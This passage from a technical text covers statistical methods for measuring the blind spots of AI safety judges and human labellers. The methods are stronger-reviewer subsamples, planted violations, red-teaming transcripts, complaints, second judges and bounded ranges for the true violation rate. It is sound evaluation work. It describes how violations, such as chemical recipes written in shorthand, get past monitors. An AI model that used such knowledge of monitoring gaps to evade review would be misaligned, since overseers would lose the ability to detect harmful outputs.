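The most direct way to measure a blind spot is to add a third stage of review. After the judge scores the whole log and labellers read a random sample, stronger reviewers reread a random part of that sample. These reviewers could be specialists with more time, tools and subject knowledge. They should not see the earlier labels, which could influence them.

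Let xᵢ be 1 if the stronger reviewer would mark output i as violating and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the chance that output i goes to review once labellers have read it. The estimator is the mean judge score plus two weighted corrections:

X̂ = (1/N) × [the sum of sᵢ over the log + the sum of (hᵢ − sᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled sample + the sum of (xᵢ − hᵢ)/(πᵢ × κᵢ) over the reviewed subsample]

The middle sum uses the labels to correct the judge, and the last sum uses the stronger reviews to correct the labels. Averaged over all possible subsamples, the last sum equals the sum of (xᵢ − hᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled sample. Adding the middle sum cancels the labels hᵢ and leaves the difference estimator for xᵢ, so the estimate is design-unbiased for X, the rate the stronger reviewers would report for the whole log. As before, replacing sᵢ with the regression prediction pᵢ gives a GREG version with a very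 small bias.

For a simple random sample of n labelled outputs and a simple random subsample of m reviewed ones, the variance in a large log is

variance of X̂ ≈ Var(x − p)/n + Var(x − h) × (1/m − 1/n)

The first term is what the variance would be if the reviewers had read all n outputs. The second is the extra variance from reading only m of them, and it depends on how often reviewers and labellers disagree.

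Suppose labellers read 2,000 outputs from the example log, and specialists who recognise all of the violations reread some of these.

| Outputs reviewed | Unrecognised violations expected among them | Chance of finding none | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.48 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2% | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 8 | under 0.1% | 0.24 |

The estimate now averages 1.4% instead of 1.0%, but it is very noisy when the review is small. With 400 reviews, each unrecognised violation that the specialists find represents 2,500 in the log and raises the estimate by 0.25 points. With 200 reviews, the typical error is 0.48 points, slightly more than the 0.45 points from ignoring the blind spot.

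If 400 reviews produce no disagreement, the second correction and its estimated variance are both zero. The rule of three gives a better idea of the uncertainty, with an upper bound that implies up to 0.75% of the log could still be violations that the labellers miss.

Having specialists review every output that the labellers or the judge flagged improves the estimate only slightly. In a sample of 2,000, the labellers mark about 20 outputs and the judge alone flags about 40 more. If the specialists review all 60 and use their other 340 reviews on a random selection of the rest, the standard error falls from 0.37 to 0.35 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from violations that both the labellers and the judge missed, which are scattered among the roughly 1,940 outputs that neither flagged.

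Ordinary labels are still useful alongside specialist reviews. If a review costs ten times as much as a label, 2,000 labels and 400 reviews cost the same as 600 reviews alone. The combination gives a standard error of 0.37 points, compared with 0.43 for the 600 reviews used with the judge's scores. At that price ratio, the best plan sends about 24% of the labelled outputs to specialist review.

All of this estimates the rate of violations that the stronger reviewers would recognise, which may differ from the true rate. If the specialists recognise only 3,000 of the 4,000 violations, the estimate averages 1.3%. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical tests, warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. A developer should therefore say who the stronger reviewers were and what they could check.

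### Planted violations

A developer can also mix known violations into the labelling queue and count how many the labellers catch. The planted outputs are not part of the log, so the developer removes them before estimating the log's violation rate. Planting known harmless outputs in the same way measures the labellers' false-positive rate.

These tests work well for the kinds of violation they contain. If labellers miss all of 50 planted recipes in chemical shorthand, their recall for that kind is almost certainly below 6%, and the developer can train them or send such outputs to a chemist. Repeating the test monthly can also show whether a change in the human-label rate comes from the labellers, as it may have on Instagram.

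But someone has to think of each kind of violation before planting it. If nobody on the team knows about the chemical shorthand, nobody plants examples of it, and the measured recall could be 95% while the labellers catch only 71% of the violations in the log. Planting more examples of the same kinds makes the 95% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 71%.

Even a team that knows about both kinds of violation needs to know how common each is to estimate overall recall. Suppose recall is 100% for ordinary violations and zero for shorthand. Overall recall is 71% if shorthand makes up 29% of the violations, and 95% if it makes up 5%. The planted test cannot distinguish these cases because the developer chose its mix of violations.

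Red-teaming transcripts provide a related test. Hui and Walter describe an earlier proposal by Greenberg and Jekel to measure missed cases in a population where nearly everyone is sick, and false alarms in one where nearly everyone is healthy. For the newer tuberculosis test, this gave a miss rate of 3.4% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%, close to the 3.1% and 1.6% from Hui and Walter's two-population method. Successful red-team attacks could serve as the population where nearly every case is positive. They are likely to include more unexpected violations than examples written by the labelling team, but their mix of violations still differs from that of ordinary users.

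### Complaints, outcomes, other judges and specialists

A complaint can expose a blind spot because the user may know something that the labellers do not. A chemist may notice a dangerous recipe, and a patient may notice advice that contradicts a doctor's. If a specialist confirms that the output violates the policy, but labellers who haven't seen the complaint pass it, the developer has found a real example of a blind spot.

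The number of complaints is still weak evidence of the rate, because some users never report content they wanted. In a log of a million outputs, 50 confirmed complaints show that at least 50 outputs, or 0.005%, are such violations, and an absence of complaints shows almost nothing. Complaints are mainly useful as leads. Once a specialist understands the shorthand in one complaint, the team can search the log for it and have specialists label a random sample of the matches.

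Later outcomes, such as whether code runs or a cited paper exists, come closest to the "unrelated bases" that Hui and Walter had in mind, because they don't depend on how convincing the reply looked. But many violations have no observable outcome, or have one that the developer is unlikely to see. A user who receives instructions for making a toxin may never use them, and encouragement of self-harm can do damage that nobody traces to a conversation.

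Running a second automated judge is cheaper than specialist review, but judges of different designs often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an output is harmless. It is more useful to review the outputs on which they disagree. Suppose a second judge with a chemistry database flags 5,000 outputs that the first judge passed, and 1,500 of them are violations that labellers would miss. Specialists who read a random 100 of those 5,000 would find about 30 such violations on average, compared with about 0.3 in a random 100 of all the outputs that the first judge passed.

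The developer could then estimate that the blind spot adds at least 0.15 percentage points to the rate. The true figure is higher because the other 1,500 violations that both the first judge and the labellers miss remain undetected. If the second judge had flagged nothing, that might have been because it had the same blind spot.

Teams that use several judges should keep each judge's verdict as well as the number of votes, because the verdicts can narrow the estimate. Chen and colleagues used limits on each judge's error rates to calculate a range for the true rate in their toxicity data, which was 65%. The range was 50% to 71% when they knew which judge had flagged each reply, and 35% to 73% when they knew only the number of flags.

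Specialist panels can recognise violations that general labellers cannot, but each specialist covers a narrow field. If the chemical recipes all occur among 20,000 conversations about chemistry, a chemist who reads 100 of these at random would find about 20 recipes, but would probably find none in 100 random outputs from the whole log. Having chemists read chemistry conversations measures the blind spot in chemistry quite precisely and provides no information about, for example, coded threats in a language that none of them reads. If specialists also spend part of their time on a random sample of the whole log, the developer has some chance of finding a problem in a field nobody suspected.

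### Reporting a range

When the labellers' error rates are uncertain, the developer can state limits on them and report every true rate that is compatible with those limits. Let a be the lowest plausible recall and φ the highest plausible false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues prove a general result for imperfect raters, which for labellers gives

(H − φ)/(1 − φ) ≤ T ≤ H/a

or a lower limit of zero if H is below φ. The upper limit is the true rate if labellers catch only a share a of the violations and every mark is correct. The lower limit applies if they catch every violation but also raise as many false alarms as φ allows.

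This range is different from a sampling interval, which reflects only the random choice of outputs to label. To include both kinds of uncertainty, the developer can put the lower end of the sampling interval into the left side of the formula and the upper end into the right. In the example log, 2,000 labels typically give an estimate of 1.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.4%.

| Minimum recall | Maximum false-positive rate | True rate if H is exactly 1.0% | True rate with sampling error |
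|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 0.9% to 1.4% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.9% to 2.0% | 0.5% to 2.8% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.4% | 0.1% to 2.0% |

More labels would narrow the ranges in the last column towards those in the column before it, but no further. A report could state the third row like this: "Labellers would mark 1.0% of outputs as violating (95% interval 0.6% to 1.4%). If they catch at least 70% of violations and wrongly mark at most 0.1% of harmless outputs, the true rate is between 0.5% and 2.0%."

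The range can exclude the true rate if the limits it assumes are wrong. The labellers' actual recall in this log is 71%, so a developer who assumed at least 90% would get a range of 0.9% to 1.1% even with unlimited labels, which excludes the true 1.4%. The report should therefore give the source of the limits. A planted test supports a minimum recall only for the kinds of violation it included. A specialist review of a random sample is better evidence, although it may cover few violations. If specialists found 28 violations in 2,000 outputs and the labellers had caught 20 of them, the measured recall would be 71%, but its one-sided 95% lower limit would be only about 54%. Using 54% as the minimum would raise the upper limit for the true rate from 1.4% to about 1.8%, before accounting for sampling error in H.

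Chen and colleagues make the same adjustment in their toxicity data. Replacing the measured error rates with cautious limits widened the range from 50–71% to 47–74%. They measured recall on 650 toxic replies, far more violations than a safety team is likely to find in a random sample.

A developer who cannot defend a particular minimum can instead calculate the minimum that the decision requires. If a true rate above 2% would delay a release, an estimate of 1.0% is reassuring if labellers catch at least half of the violations. At the upper end of the sampling interval, they would have to catch at least 70%.

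The same calculation works for comparisons. Suppose the human-label rate falls from 1.0% to 0.6% with a new model. Ignoring sampling error and false alarms, the old model's true rate was at least 1.0%. The new model is therefore certainly better if labellers catch more than 60% of its violations. In the earlier example of a false improvement, they caught only 43% of the new model's violations.
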